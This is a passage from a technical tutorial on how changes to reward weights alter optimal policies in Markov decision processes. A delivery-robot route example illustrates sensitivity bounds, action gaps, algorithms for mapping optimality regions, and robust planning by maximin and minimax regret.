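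The flip distance has the opposite weakness, since it measures only the direction in which the route changes soonest. At (1, 0.55) it is just 0.045, even though the weight on mud could more than triple before the route changed. If the designer is confident about the weight on time and unsure only about mud, the range of mud weights from 0.5 to 2 is more useful.

When only one number varies, we can list every value at which the optimal policy changes. *Global Algorithms for Mean-Variance Optimization in Markov Decision Processes* (2023) proves that, for a family of problems with one parameter, "critical points" divide the parameter's range into intervals, each with a constant optimal policy. For the robot, with time fixed at 1, the critical points are 0.5 and 2.

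Testing a grid of values is less exact, because it shows only which two neighboring values a boundary lies between, not how close it is to either. In a case study in *Exact sensitivity analysis of Markov reward processes via algebraic geometry* (2024), a conventional analysis places a cost-effectiveness boundary between 0.7 and 0.8, whereas an algebraic calculation places it very close to 0.7. The process in that paper has no actions to choose between, but grids have the same limitation when used to tune reward weights.

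### The same weights on another map

Suppose the city opens route E, which takes 5 minutes and crosses 3.5 metres of mud. It is the cheapest route for ρ between 0.4 and about 0.67. Nobody has touched the weights, yet the vectors that disagreed now agree, and the vectors that agreed now disagree:

| Weights | Original map | With route E |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0.45) | A | E |
| (1, 0.55) | B | E |
| (1, 1.95) | B | B |

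The flip distance from (1, 0.55) rises from 0.045 to 0.097, and the nearest boundary is now between E and B. If the city closes A instead of opening E, B's only remaining boundary is with C, and the flip distance rises to 0.65.

A change in the map can also change the optimal route, even if the weights stay the same. Suppose roadworks add fifteen seconds to route B on the original map. The boundary between A and B moves from 0.5 to 0.5625, past the designer's 0.55, so the robot switches to A.

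A flip distance therefore depends on both the weight vector and the environment. If a company uses the same weights for its robots in a second city, the exchange rate between minutes and mud stays the same, but the company has to recalculate everything else in this section.

### A continuous return and a discontinuous policy

Write μ₁, μ₂, … for the corners of the polytope of feature counts. The best return under w is

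V(w) = max over i of w · μᵢ.

The terms are linear in w, so their maximum is continuous, convex and piecewise linear. The robot's lowest cost is a minimum of linear functions, so it is concave.

Within a region, the slope of V with respect to one weight is the optimal policy's count of that feature. The graph of the robot's lowest cost therefore bends but doesn't jump at ρ = 0.5, where the robot switches from A to B, so a designer who watches only the total cost while tuning could easily miss the switch.

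*The Policy Cliff* (Xu, 2025) proves a set of theorems about this contrast. Xu developed them to explain abrupt changes in language models trained by reinforcement learning, but they apply to decision processes generally. The first theorem is that if no one-step reward changes by more than ε, no Q-value changes by more than ε/(1 − γ). The Q-value of an action in a state is the return from taking that action once and acting optimally afterwards.

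To see why, let x be the largest change in any Q-value. A Q-value is an immediate reward plus γ times the expected best Q-value in the next state. The first part changes by at most ε and the second by at most γx, so x ≤ ε + γx, which gives x ≤ ε/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.9, an error of at most 0.01 in each reward shifts a Q-value by at most 0.1.

The policy has no such bound. Xu proves that the policy varies continuously with the reward wherever each state has a single best action and still has one under all nearby rewards. With finitely many actions, the policy then stays the same under small enough changes in the reward, as we would expect inside an optimality region.

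At a tie the map from rewards to policies is discontinuous. Suppose a₁ and a₂ are both optimal in some state, and the planner's rule for breaking ties selects a₁. Xu raises the Q-value of a₂ by a small amount ε, leaves those of the other tied actions alone, and works backwards to the reward that would produce the new Q-values:

R(s, a) = Q(s, a) − γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) max over a′ of Q(s′, a′).

This reward differs from the original by at most (1 + γ)ε, and a₂ is strictly best under it. Since ε can be arbitrarily small, so can the change in reward that makes the planner switch to a₂.

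Breaking ties at random doesn't remove the jump in behavior. If the planner chooses uniformly among m tied actions, the same tiny change moves all the probability onto one of them. Xu measures the jump by total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same set of outcomes. Here the distance is (m − 1)/m, which is at least one half.

Xu allows any change to the reward, including one that affects a single action in a single state, but a designer who can adjust only a handful of weights has less freedom. If two tied actions have d(s, a) = 0, they tie under every weight vector. If d(s, a) is not zero, as for A and B at (1, 0.5), an arbitrarily small change to the weights along d or against it breaks the tie.

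The jumps can be large in applied models too. *Robust Policies For Proactive ICU Transfers* (2020) studies when a hospital should move patients to intensive care before their condition becomes critical, with policies that transfer patients above a severity threshold. Raising one reward parameter by about 8%, from 240 to 260, moves the optimal threshold from 8 to 4. These policies are optimized for the worst case in a set of transition probabilities, so the cones of the previous section don't strictly apply. But for any fixed threshold, the hospital's simulated performance stays stable as the reward parameters change, much as a route's minutes and mud stay the same when the designer changes the weights.

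### Smoothing the jump

One way to remove the discontinuity is *entropy regularization*, which rewards the agent for being unpredictable by adding α times the entropy of the action probabilities, −Σ p log p, to the reward at every step. The optimal policy then takes each action with probability proportional to exp(Q/α), where Q is the action's value, including future entropy bonuses. The choices are widely spread when the *temperature* α is high and concentrate on the best action as it falls.

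Xu proves that if no one-step reward changes by more than ε, this policy's action probabilities in any state change by at most ε / (2α(1 − γ)) in total variation distance.

For the robot's single decision, the factor 1 − γ drops out. Moving from (1, 0.55) to (1, 0.45) changes the cost of route A by 0.6, more than that of any other route, so with α = 1 the bound on the shift is 0.30. The actual shift is 0.10:

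| Route | Probability at (1, 0.55) | Probability at (1, 0.45) |
|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 50% |
| B | 49% | 41% |
| C | 3% | 2% |
| D | 9% | 7% |

Xu describes what is lost by randomizing as a degree of suboptimality, which we can calculate here. At (1, 0.55), the randomized robot does 0.31 worse on average than it would by always taking B. If it flipped to A, it would do only 0.2 worse, so in this case randomizing is worse than the jump it is meant to prevent. The robot also takes D on about one trip in eleven, although no choice of the two weights makes D optimal.

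A lower temperature loses less reward but makes the policy change more abruptly as the weights change. With α = 0.1, the loss at (1, 0.55) falls to 0.024, but the probability of taking A rises from 12% to 88% between the two weight vectors.

The lost return is also bounded. The regularized policy maximizes the sum of return and entropy bonus, so its return is below the best return by at most the entropy bonus it receives. With |A| actions, this bonus is at most α log |A| / (1 − γ). Doubling the temperature α therefore halves the bound on sensitivity and doubles the bound on lost return.

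### What a flip costs

The optimal policy changes abruptly at a boundary, but near the boundary the two policies have almost equal returns. A planner that lands slightly on the wrong side therefore chooses a policy nearly as good as the best one, at least according to the reward.

Suppose w is the true weight vector and the robot plans with w′. Let π be optimal for w and π′ for w′, and write Δμ = μ(π) − μ(π′). The loss is w · Δμ. Since π′ is optimal for w′, we know that w′ · Δμ ≤ 0, and therefore

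loss = w · Δμ ≤ (w − w′) · Δμ ≤ ‖w − w′‖ ‖Δμ‖.

*Priced Motion Through Optimal Faces* (Hidajat, 2026) applies this argument to rewards that change between rounds while the agent keeps its previous policy.

If the true weights are (1, 0.55) and the robot plans with (1, 0.45), it takes A at a true cost of 7.3, when B would have cost 7.1. The loss is 0.2, which is within the bound of 0.45. Since time has a weight of 1 per minute, this loss is equivalent to a delay of twelve seconds. The loss is small even though the routes are very different, because A crosses 6 metres of mud instead of 2 but arrives two minutes earlier, and these differences nearly cancel in the total cost.

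Both factors in the bound matter. The first, the distance between the weight vectors, can be large without causing any loss if both vectors lie in the same region. In one of Hidajat's experiments, on a problem with a single state, the losses moved a total distance of about 2,600 on average but stayed inside one cone, and a learner that kept its old policy had almost no regret.

The second factor depends on the environment. Hidajat constructs pairs of decision processes with H steps in which the same change to a single reward makes the old policy suboptimal, but the policy loses H − 1 times as much reward in one process as in the other. In the process with the smaller loss, the change affects one step, while in the other the agent should take a different route for the whole run. Hidajat also considers processes in which the agent loses a fixed margin at every step from its first wrong turn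 onwards. With 20 steps, the agent loses 20 times as much from a wrong turn at the first step as from one at the last.

### When a cheap flip still matters

This reassurance holds only if the true weights are close to the ones in use. A designer choosing between 0.45 and 0.55 risks a loss of only 0.2 if one of those values is right. But if the customer really values a metre of mud at 3 minutes, the weights are (1, 3), and the totals are 22 minutes for A, 12 for B and 10 for C. Neither candidate weight leads to C, the best route, and choosing the one that leads to A instead of B adds 10 minutes.

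Small corrections in such a case can make behavior worse before they make it better. *PolyStepOR* gives an example with three decisions, whose true costs are 1, 0 and 2, and an optimizer controlled by one parameter. As the parameter rises from 0 to 1, the optimizer first chooses the decision with cost 1, then switches to the one with cost 2 at 0.62 and to the one with cost 0 at 0.98. A designer who stopped at 0.7 would see worse behavior and probably turn back. For linear rewards, the true return never falls if the designer moves the weights in a straight line towards the true weights, but a designer who could identify that line would have little need to tune them.

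The loss bound also covers only what the features measure. Suppose route A crosses a school playground. With weights of (1, 0.45), the robot prefers A to B by 0.2, which is equivalent to twelve seconds. If keeping off the playground is worth more than that, B is the better route. The designer can't learn this from the return, which depends only on minutes and mud.

Xu proves a version of this for ties, with the true reward split into the part used in training and a missing part. If, in some state the trained policy visits, an action is optimal under the training reward and would also improve on the policy under the missing part, then the trained policy is strictly suboptimal for the true reward. The theorem requires an exact tie, but the policy is also suboptimal without one whenever an alternative's advantage under the missing part exceeds its disadvantage under the training reward, which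 is small near a boundary.

Flips therefore matter most to designers who doubt that their list of features is complete. If it is complete and the weights are nearly right, the policies on the two sides of a nearby boundary are almost equally good, and the designer can accept either.

### The action gap as a warning for each state

The *action gap* shows the designer in which states behavior is fragile, which a single flip distance for the whole policy can't do. *A Geometric Theory of Decision Boundaries in Structured Markov Decision Processes* (Pokou, 2026) defines the gap as the Q-value of the optimal action minus that of the best alternative. At (1, 0.55), the gap at the robot's depot is 0.2, the difference in cost between A and B.

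Pokou proves that if every Q-value is accurate to within ε, the optimal action can't change in any state where the gap exceeds 2ε. The factor of two allows for the worst case, in which the best action loses ε and its rival gains ε. Combining this with Xu's bound on Q-values gives a warning in terms of the reward itself. If no one-step reward changes by more than ε, a state's action is safe as long as

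action gap > 2ε / (1 − γ).

With γ = 0.95 and ε = 0.01, the threshold is 0.4. The designer can list the states with smaller gaps and check what would happen if the robot took the second-best action in each. Many of these states will be false alarms, because the test assumes that every change in the reward works against the current action.

Hidajat gives a similar test for whole policies. Its margin is the gap between the best return and the return of the best suboptimal corner of the polytope. If every policy's estimated return is off by less than half this margin, planning with the estimates causes no loss. For the robot at (1, 0.55), the margin is again 0.2, so errors below 0.1 cause no loss.

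For a policy that is optimal from every state, the gap at s is the smallest value of w · d(s, a) over the alternative actions. The flip distance is the smallest value after each is divided by ‖d(s, a)‖, so a state with a smaller gap can have a larger flip distance. Suppose that further along route B the robot chooses between two mud-free alleys, one six seconds longer than the other. The gap there is 0.1 minutes, half the gap at the depot. But the alleys differ by 0.1 in time and not at all in mud, so their flip distance is 0.1/0.1 = 1, over twenty times the depot's. The weight on time would have to fall to zero before the robot became indifferent between the alleys.

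*Classification-based Approximate Policy Iteration* (2014) describes a trade-off for agents that use estimated Q-values. The smaller the gap between two actions' Q-values, the more likely the agent is to confuse them, but the less it loses if it does. As with the loss bound, the small loss is reassuring only to the extent that the reward measures everything that matters.

*Increasing the Action Gap* (2015) reports experiments in which the gap is central to how well agents perform when they act on approximate Q-values. The paper changes how the agent computes these values so that the gaps widen while optimal behavior stays the same. This makes the agent less vulnerable to its own estimation errors, but it doesn't protect a designer who has chosen the wrong weights. Each choice of weights still leads to the same optimal behavior as before, so the boundaries between the regions don't move.

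## How many regions there are, and how they are computed

We found the delivery robot's three regions by comparing four routes. This doesn't work for larger problems, which can easily have millions of policies. To map the weights completely, a designer needs to know how many policies have their own region and how to find them without comparing every pair of policies.

### Worst-case counts

There are at most |A|^|S| regions, because that is the number of deterministic policies. Barrett and Narayanan (2008) point out in *Learning All Optimal Policies with Multiple Criteria* that, in the worst case, every one of these policies is optimal for some weight vector. This happens, for example, if each state-action pair has its own feature. The weights can then give a reward of 1 to the actions chosen by any given policy and 0 to all others. If every state has a positive chance of being the starting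 state, that policy does better than every other deterministic policy.

With only two features, there might be far fewer regions. The best-studied case is finding the shortest path through a network. Each node is a state and each road out of it is an action, with no randomness or discounting. A road's length is b + aλ, where b and a are its two feature values and λ is the ratio of the weights, like ρ for the delivery robot.

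Carstensen proved in 1983 that some networks with n nodes have n^Ω(log n) regions, and Mulmuley and Shah simplified the proof in 2001. The notation means the count is at least n^(c log n) for some positive constant c once n is large. This bound grows faster than any fixed power of n but more slowly than an exponential.

Gusfield's upper limit of n^(log n + O(1)), with logarithms to base 2, nearly matches the lower limit. *Parametric Shortest Paths in Planar Graphs* (Gajjar and Radhakrishnan, 2019) reviews the argument, which relies on the regions being convex. Suppose the nodes form layers of n nodes each. Every route passes through one node of the middle layer, and the best route through a given middle node joins the best first half to the best second half. As λ increases, either half may change, but a replaced half never becomes best again, because the values of λ for which it is best form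 a single interval. If each half has at most f regions, it changes at most f − 1 times, so there are at most 2f − 1 best routes through this node. With n middle nodes, the network has fewer than 2nf regions. Doubling the number of layers therefore multiplies the limit by about 2n, and it takes about log n doublings to reach n layers.

For three features, Gajjar and Radhakrishnan prove an upper limit of n^((log n)² + O(log n)). Their method fails for more than three.

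### How a network multiplies its regions

The lower bound comes from a construction that works like an odometer, where the units wheel goes through all its digits each time the tens wheel moves by one. Each step takes a network that already has many regions and joins three copies of it with a new part called the link.

The link offers a choice of roads numbered from 0 to n. Apart from a constant factor, the cost of road r includes r(r + 1)/2 − rλ/N, where N = n². Switching from road r − 1 to road r lowers the cost once λ exceeds rN, so the best choice moves up one road at a time as λ increases.

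By itself, the link would have a best road that moves through the numbered roads only once as λ increases. But each road leads to its own entrance of the next copy, and higher-numbered entrances cost more. The surcharge depends on which of the old network's intervals λ is in, and it cancels the advantage the higher-numbered roads have gained so far. At the start of each old interval, the best choice therefore returns to road 1 and then moves through the roads again. The other two copies set the surcharges at the entrances of the new network, so that the new network can be used as a copy in the next step.

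Each step roughly triples the size of the network and splits every interval into n. After log n steps, the tripling has multiplied the size by about n^1.585, and there are n^(log n) regions.

The roads of the link cross each other, so this network is not *planar*, meaning that we can't draw it on paper without crossings. Nikolova had conjectured that planar networks have only polynomially many regions, which would have helped with planning on street maps. Gajjar and Radhakrishnan disproved the conjecture by placing a new node at every crossing and dividing each road's cost among its pieces. A route can now turn off at a crossing, but this never lowers the cost. The cost rises with the square of a road's slope, so a route that mixes steep and shallow pieces has a higher cost than the straight road between the same two ends.

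These results are about very large networks. In the planar proof, a network with at most 6n⁸ nodes has n^⌊log n⌋ regions. The number of regions exceeds this bound on the nodes only once n reaches 512, where the bound is about 3 × 10²². At that size, the proof also allows feature values with as many as 25,000 binary digits. The proof rules out a general guarantee that there are few regions, but it doesn't show that the network of an ordinary city has many.

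### When there are few regions

With two features, there are few regions if one of them is a whole number with a small total. Suppose the features of a route are its travel time and its number of muddy streets, which is always between 0 and K. Among routes with the same number of muddy streets, only the fastest can be best, as long as time has a positive weight. Each region therefore has its own number of muddy streets, so there are at most K + 1 regions. A city with 20 muddy streets has at most 21 regions, even with billions of routes and arbitrary travel times.

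The argument works only for deterministic moves without discounting, because expected or discounted totals are usually not whole numbers. For a closely related problem, where the coefficient of λ in each road's cost is either 0 or −1, Karp and Orlin found an algorithm that takes on the order of nm log n steps for n nodes and m roads. *A Survey of Exact and Approximation Algorithms for Linear-Parametric Optimization Problems* (Nemesch, Ruzika and colleagues, 2025) describes this algorithm and other easy cases. For example, a network built up from single roads by repeatedly joining smaller networks end to end or side by side has at most m regions.

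### Stepping from region to region

The geometric traversal algorithm of Oh and Kim explores the graph of adjoining regions. It starts from a weight set, the collection of weight vectors that the designer considers possible, described by linear inequalities. It then proceeds as follows:

1. Choose any weight vector in the set, find an optimal policy for it, and put the policy on a list.
2. Write down the one-step inequalities that define this policy's region.
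3. For each inequality, use a linear program to look for an allowed weight vector that violates this inequality by at least a small amount δ and satisfies all the others.
4. If there is such a vector, find an optimal policy for it. If the policy is new, add it to the list.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for every policy on the list until no new ones appear.

Suppose the delivery robot's weight on time is fixed at 1 and its weight on mud can be anything from 0 to 3. At a mud weight of 0.2, the best route is A. Route A beats B up to a weight of 0.5 and beats C up to 1. Any weight that satisfies the inequality for B also satisfies the one for C, so the inequality for C is redundant and the algorithm ignores it. A weight slightly above 0.5 violates only the inequality for B, and planning for this weight finds route B. From B's region, the same procedure leads to C.

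Each region requires at most |S||A| linear programs and the same number of planner runs, regardless of how many regions are already on the list. The total time is therefore proportional to the number of regions.

When regions are thin, the algorithm can miss them if δ is too large. For example, the robot with two slightly different depots switches from A to B at ρ = 0.5 at the first depot and at 0.475 at the second. Starting below 0.475, the algorithm looks for a weight that violates the second depot's inequality and satisfies the first's. If δ is more than 0.1 minutes, there is no such weight. There is also no weight that violates the first depot's inequality and satisfies the second's, so the search stops after finding one region.

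Duplicate inequalities cause the same problem. If the two depots are identical, no weight can violate one inequality and satisfy its duplicate, so a program has to merge the duplicates before it starts.

### πWitness and the measured run times

Oh and Kim designed their algorithm to replace πWitness, an earlier algorithm from Regan and Boutilier's *Robust Policy Computation in Reward-Uncertain MDPs Using Nondominated Policies* (2010). πWitness also keeps a list of policies. It takes each policy on the list, changes the action in one state, and uses a linear program to look for a weight vector under which the changed policy has a higher value than every policy on the list. Such a vector is a "witness" that the list is incomplete, so the algorithm computes an optimal policy for that vector and adds it to the list. Regan and Boutilier prove that if any policy with its own region is missing,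 at least one of these one-action changes has a witness.

The linear program has one constraint for each policy on the list, so it gets slower as the list grows. The linear programs in the geometric traversal stay the same size.

Regan and Boutilier ran πWitness on random problems in which the reward was a sum of terms, each depending on one yes-or-no attribute of the state. An attribute needs two numbers, one for "yes" and one for "no". These are the averages over 20 problems of each kind:

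| States | Numbers in the reward | Regions | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 3.5 | 0.06 seconds |
| 16 | 4 | 7.2 | 0.4 seconds |
| 64 | 4 | 11.3 | 4.9 seconds |
| 64 | 6 | 760 | 20 minutes |
| 64 | 8 | 6,116 | 22 hours |

Increasing the number of states 16-fold gave about three times as many regions, while doubling how many numbers the reward contains gave over 500 times as many. Even with only two actions per state, 64 states allow about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ policies, so only a tiny fraction of policies had regions. However, the weight set in each problem was a box around one underlying reward, so these counts leave out any regions outside the box.

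Oh and Kim found far more regions in their own random problems, where each state had five actions. They report that their exact algorithm was faster than πWitness by orders of magnitude. They also tested an approximate version, which draws a random straight line through the weight set and follows it from one region to the next. Finding where a line leaves a region takes only divisions, with no linear programs. The table compares this version with πWitness. Both ran until their lists were good enough for a robust-planning calculation to come within 5% of the exact answer:

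| States | Reward dimensions | Regions | Time along lines | Policies found | Time for πWitness | Policies found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 2 | 31 | 0.3 s | 13 | 2.5 s | 14 |
| 32 | 3 | 716 | 3.3 s | 155 | 109 s | 71 |
| 64 | 3 | 1,252 | 22 s | 442 | 357 s | 50 |
| 64 | 4 | 10,697 | 26 s | 730 | 243 s | 72 |

When the target was 1% instead of 5%, πWitness hit the 20-minute time limit on all but the smallest problems. But it needed fewer policies to reach 5% on the larger problems, because it prioritizes the policies that improve the list most.

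With 64 states and four reward dimensions, one paper reports about 11 regions and the other about 10,700. Regan and Boutilier's count is lower partly because, as with the two cell colors earlier, only the difference between the two numbers for each attribute affects behavior, so their four numbers reduce to two differences. A designer therefore can't predict the number of regions from the number of states and weights alone.

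### Optimistic linear support, by hand

A *convex coverage set* contains an optimal policy for every weight vector. Alegre, Bazzan and da Silva (2022), in *Optimistic Linear Support and Successor Features*, describe optimistic linear support as a leading method for building one. The method selects which weight vectors to plan for and keeps their number as small as possible.

For any weight vector, the optimal return is at least the return of the best policy on the current list, and we want to find where the gap between them is largest. Within the part of the weight space where one listed policy is the best on the list, the optimal return is convex and that policy's return is linear in the weights, so the gap is convex. A convex function on a polytope reaches its maximum at a corner, so we only need to test the corners, which lie where listed policies tie and at the ends of the weight set.

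For the delivery robot, let x be mud's share of the total weight, so that the weights are (1 − x, x). The costs are 4 + 2x for A, 6 − 4x for B, 10 − 10x for C and 8 − 6.5x for D. We begin at the two ends, x = 0 and x = 1, and then test each point where two listed routes tie:

| x | Reason for the test | Lowest cost on the list | Optimistic limit | Planner's result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | end of the range | none yet | none yet | A, cost 4 |
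| 1 | end of the range | none yet | none yet | C, cost 0 |
| 1/2 | A and C tie | 5 | 2 | B, cost 4 |
| 1/3 | A and B tie | 4.67 | 4 | nothing cheaper |
| 2/3 | B and C tie | 3.33 | 2.67 | nothing cheaper |

The optimistic limit is the lowest cost the planner could still find. The true lowest cost is a concave function of x, so it can't fall below the straight line between two known values. At x = 1/2, the line from 4 to 0 has a height of 2, so a new route could lower the cost by up to 3. When several points are untested, the algorithm tests the one with the largest possible reduction. Here the last two are tied at 0.67.

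Five runs of the planner find all three regions and their exact boundaries. The last two runs find no new routes, but we need them to be sure that none are missing. Route D never appears because it is worse than the best route at every point we tested. Even at x = 2/3, where it comes closest, it is worse by 0.33.

With two features, this procedure is the same as the much older Eisner–Severance method. According to Nemesch and colleagues, it runs the planner between 2B − 1 and 3B − 2 times to find B regions, or five to seven times for the robot. It needs more than 2B − 1 runs only if the planner returns policies that tie for best on a boundary but are not optimal anywhere else.

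With more features, the points to test are corners where several regions meet, and these can far outnumber the regions. Regan and Boutilier, in *Robust Online Optimization of Reward-uncertain MDPs*, tested a method of this type on random problems with 128 states. It was faster than πWitness when the reward had six dimensions, but the advantage shrank with eight. Its main benefit is that it limits, at every step, how much return the list could be missing, so the designer can decide when to stop early. After 500 policies, the limit was below 1% of its starting value, and after 2,000 it was close to 0.1%.

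### Planning once, or for all weights at once

The search algorithm of Li and colleagues runs the planner only once, to find a first optimal policy. It relies on their theorem that policies at adjacent corners almost surely differ in the action at only one state. The algorithm evaluates all |S|(|A| − 1) policies that differ from the current one in a single state's action, discards those that another beats on every feature, and computes the convex hull of the rest together with the current policy. Li and colleagues prove that this hull and the full polytope have the same faces touching the current policy, counting only faces that are optimal for some strictly positive weights. The algorithm then repeats these steps at each new corner.

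This also finds the edges and faces between the corners, and therefore the randomized policies that are optimal only on boundaries. In tests with five or eight states, five to seven actions and three features, the algorithm found every such face. With four features, its run time grew more slowly than that of optimistic linear support as the number of actions increased. These problems are very small. The method also replaces each run of the planner with many policy evaluations, so the time saved depends on how much faster an evaluation is than a planner run.

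The exceptions to the theorem also affect the search. With two identical depots, it goes from "A from both" to "A from one and B from the other" and lists the second as a corner, although it lies halfway along an edge.

Barrett and Narayanan's *convex hull value iteration* plans for all weights at once. Ordinary value iteration stores one number for each state and action, the best return found so far, and updates it from the numbers for the next states. Their version stores a set of feature-count vectors instead. Each update pools the vectors for all the actions available in the next state, keeps only the corners of their convex hull, multiplies them by γ and adds the current step's features. If the next state is random, the update takes one vector from each possible next state's set, averages them, repeats this for every combination and again keeps only the corners.

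In one example, an agent collects two resources on a grid and risks attack on two of the squares. With three features and non-negative weights, there are six regions of weights. In one of these regions, the optimal behavior is to collect both resources and avoid only one of the two enemies.

The drawback is that each update takes a lot of computation. With n corners in each set and d features, a simple implementation multiplies the work of ordinary value iteration by a factor on the order of n^(2⌊d/2⌋). For 100 corners and four features, this factor is about a hundred million.

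### What random weights miss

A simpler approach is to draw weight vectors at random, plan for each one and collect the results. This finds the large regions quickly but can easily miss thin ones. In the example with two slightly different depots, the region between 0.475 and 0.5 is 1.2° wide, or 1.3% of the right angle that contains all non-negative weights. A hundred random directions have a 27% chance of missing it.

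Optimistic linear support would find this region by testing ρ = 0.4875, where "A from both" and "B from both" tie. At that point, using A from the first depot and B from the second saves 0.025 minutes (1.5 seconds) over either. A designer who cares only about return can ignore a region like this, but it matters to anyone who wants to know every behavior that the weights can produce.

Randomly drawn weights also almost never land on a boundary between regions. Li and colleagues point out that sampling will therefore almost never recover the exact set of best trade-offs if some of them are optimal only for weights on a boundary.

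### Long lists, fast lookups and learned policies

When there are too many regions to list, a short list of policies can still come close to the lowest cost for every allowed weight. For problems with two features, Nemesch and colleagues describe an algorithm whose list always includes a policy within a factor of 1 + ε of that cost. The length of the list and the number of planner runs are both polynomial in the size of the problem and 1/ε, even when the length of the exact list is not. The list may be up to twice as long as necessary, and no method that uses only the planner's outputs can guarantee a smaller factor.

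*Parametric Shortest Paths in a Linearly Interpolated Graph* (Sriraman, Barton and colleagues, 2026) gives an exact method for road networks in which each road's cost is a blend of two positive costs, such as minutes and energy. Like the hand calculation above, it tests the blend at which two known routes tie, then treats the intervals on either side separately. When several routes tie, a modified version of Dijkstra's shortest-path algorithm picks the one whose cost rises fastest or slowest with the blend, so that it stays optimal on the side being searched. For k regions, the total time is proportional to k|E| log|V|, where |E| is the number of roads and |V| the number of nodes. A designer can then change the blend and look up the new route by binary search, without planning again. The planar construction shows that k can be enormous, in which case the method is still slow.

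In larger problems, an agent may have to learn its policies by trial and error because exact planning takes too much computation. Alegre and colleagues use optimistic linear support to choose which weight vectors to train on. For each policy, the agent learns *successor features*, the feature counts that follow from taking each action in each state. Given new weights, it can use them to calculate each action's value under every learned policy, and take the action with the highest value. Alegre and colleagues prove that if the learned policies form a complete convex coverage set, this rule is optimal for any weights without further training. They also bound the loss when the set is incomplete.

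The stopping test is less reliable with learned policies, however, because they may not be optimal. In the robot example, finding no better route at x = 1/3 proved that A and B were the only routes needed between x = 0 and x = 1/2. If a training run finds no better policy at such a point, one may still exist that the agent failed to learn.

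## Planning for a whole set of weights

Even a complete map of the regions doesn't determine which route to take when the weights are uncertain. Suppose the delivery robot's designer fixes the weight on time at 1 but knows only that ρ, the number of minutes worth spending to avoid a metre of mud, lies between 0.4 and 2.5. The boundaries at 0.5 and 2 both fall inside this weight set, so routes A, B and C are all potentially optimal, but the robot can take only one of them.

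The table compares the routes at the two ends of the range. *Regret* is how much more a route costs than the best route for the same ρ. A route's cost is linear in ρ and its regret is convex, so each is largest at one of the ends.

| Route | Cost at ρ = 0.4 | Cost at ρ = 2.5 | Average of the two | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6.4 | 19 | 12.7 | 9 |
| B | 6.8 | 11 | 8.9 | 1 |
| C | 10 | 10 | 10 | 3.6 |
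| D | 8.6 | 11.75 | 10.2 | 2.2 |

### Planning for the mean weights

If the designer can attach probabilities to the weight vectors, the natural rule is to maximize the expected return. A policy's feature counts don't depend on the weights, so

E[w · μ(π)] = E[w] · μ(π).

Planning for a belief about the weights is therefore the same as planning for the mean weight vector, and an ordinary planner can do it. If ρ is equally likely to be 0.4 or 2.5, its mean is 1.45 and the robot takes B. A is better than B by 0.4 if ρ is 0.4, and C is better by 1 if ρ is 2.5, but B is close to the best route in both cases.

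The spread of the designer's belief about ρ does not affect the plan. A designer who is sure that ρ is 1.45 gets the same route as one who thinks 0.4 and 2.5 are equally likely.

The mean also depends on how long each weight vector is, although the length makes no difference to the behavior that a single vector produces. Suppose that ρ is equally likely to be 0.1 or 4. Here are three ways to write down the same two possibilities:

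| Convention | The two vectors (time, mud) | ρ of the mean vector | Route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on time is 1 | (1, 0.1) and (1, 4) | 2.05 | C |
| Weights add up to 1 | (0.91, 0.09) and (0.2, 0.8) | 0.80 | B |
| Weight on mud is 1 | (10, 1) and (0.25, 1) | 0.20 | A |

A longer vector has more influence on the average. In the last row, the vector that puts most of its weight on time is ten times as long as it is in the first, so it determines the route. No convention for setting the lengths is right in general, so the designer has to specify what a unit of reward means under each vector, for instance that a minute is equally bad under both.

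The same question comes up when a system has to serve several people. In *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation*, Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues (2026) asked people to compare the overall outcomes of allocation policies, learned a weight vector for each person and aggregated the results into one utility function. They scale the weights to add up to 1 in one normalization and the vector to have length 1 in the other, and point out that both express the same preferences. This is true of each person's vector, but averaging the vectors across people can give a different direction under each normalization.

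### Maximin

A designer who doesn't trust any probabilities can plan for the worst case instead. *Maximin* planning chooses the policy whose lowest return over the weight set is highest. In terms of costs, this is the policy with the lowest worst-case cost. The robot therefore takes C, which costs 10 whatever ρ is, rather than B, which could cost 11.

Grand-Clément shows that this rule is easy to compute when the transition probabilities are known. For a finite list of weight vectors w₁, w₂, …, the planner chooses feature counts μ from the polytope and a number t to maximize t subject to t ≤ wᵢ · μ for every i. This is a linear program. If inequalities define the weight set, linear programming duality gives another linear program that doesn't require listing the set's corners.

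Grand-Clément also proves that if the set is convex, closed and bounded, the value is the same whether the policy or the worst-case weights are chosen first. A maximin policy is therefore optimal for at least one weight vector in the set, namely one that makes the best achievable value as low as possible. For the robot, the lowest achievable cost reaches its maximum of 10 when ρ is between 2 and 2.5. C is optimal for these weights, which penalize mud heavily.

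Unlike ordinary plans, robust plans may need to be random. In one of Grand-Clément's examples, an agent chooses between two actions at every step, and either the first always gives a reward of 1 and the second 0, or the reverse. Choosing at random guarantees an expected return of 5 when γ = 0.9, while always choosing the same action guarantees only 0. The agent could raise the guarantee to 9.5 if it saw its rewards and switched actions after a first reward of 0. The standard definition of a policy rules this out because actions may depend on past states and actions but not on past rewards. If the weight set were convex, seeing the rewards wouldn't raise the guarantee, because both actions might give exactly 0.5 and the agent would learn nothing from them.

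The best robust action in a state can also depend on where the agent might have started. In another example, which lasts one step, an unknown number t between 0 and 1 affects the rewards in two states. In the first state, the better action gives a reward of 1 − t. In the second, a safe action gives 0 and a risky one gives 2t − 1. An agent that always starts in the second state should take the safe action, since t might be 0. If it is equally likely to start in either state, it should take the risky action half the time, because that action's reward rises as the first state's reward falls. With known weights, there is always a policy that is optimal from every starting state, so the agent never needs to hedge in this way.

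### Minimax regret

Maximin has an obvious weakness in the robot example. If ρ turns out to be 0.4, C costs 3.6 more than A, but the rule ignores this loss because a cost of 10 is no higher than C's worst case. *Minimax regret* compares each policy with what was achievable under the same weights. The maximum regret of a policy π over a weight set W is

MR(π) = max over w in W of [V(w) − w · μ(π)],

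where V(w) is the best return under w, and the rule picks the policy with the smallest MR. The statistician Leonard Savage suggested the criterion in the 1950s without endorsing it. Regan and Boutilier (2012), in *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes*, a paper first presented in 2009, apply it to decision processes with uncertain rewards. If the smallest maximum regret is δ, then no other policy can beat the chosen one by more than δ, whatever the true weights are.

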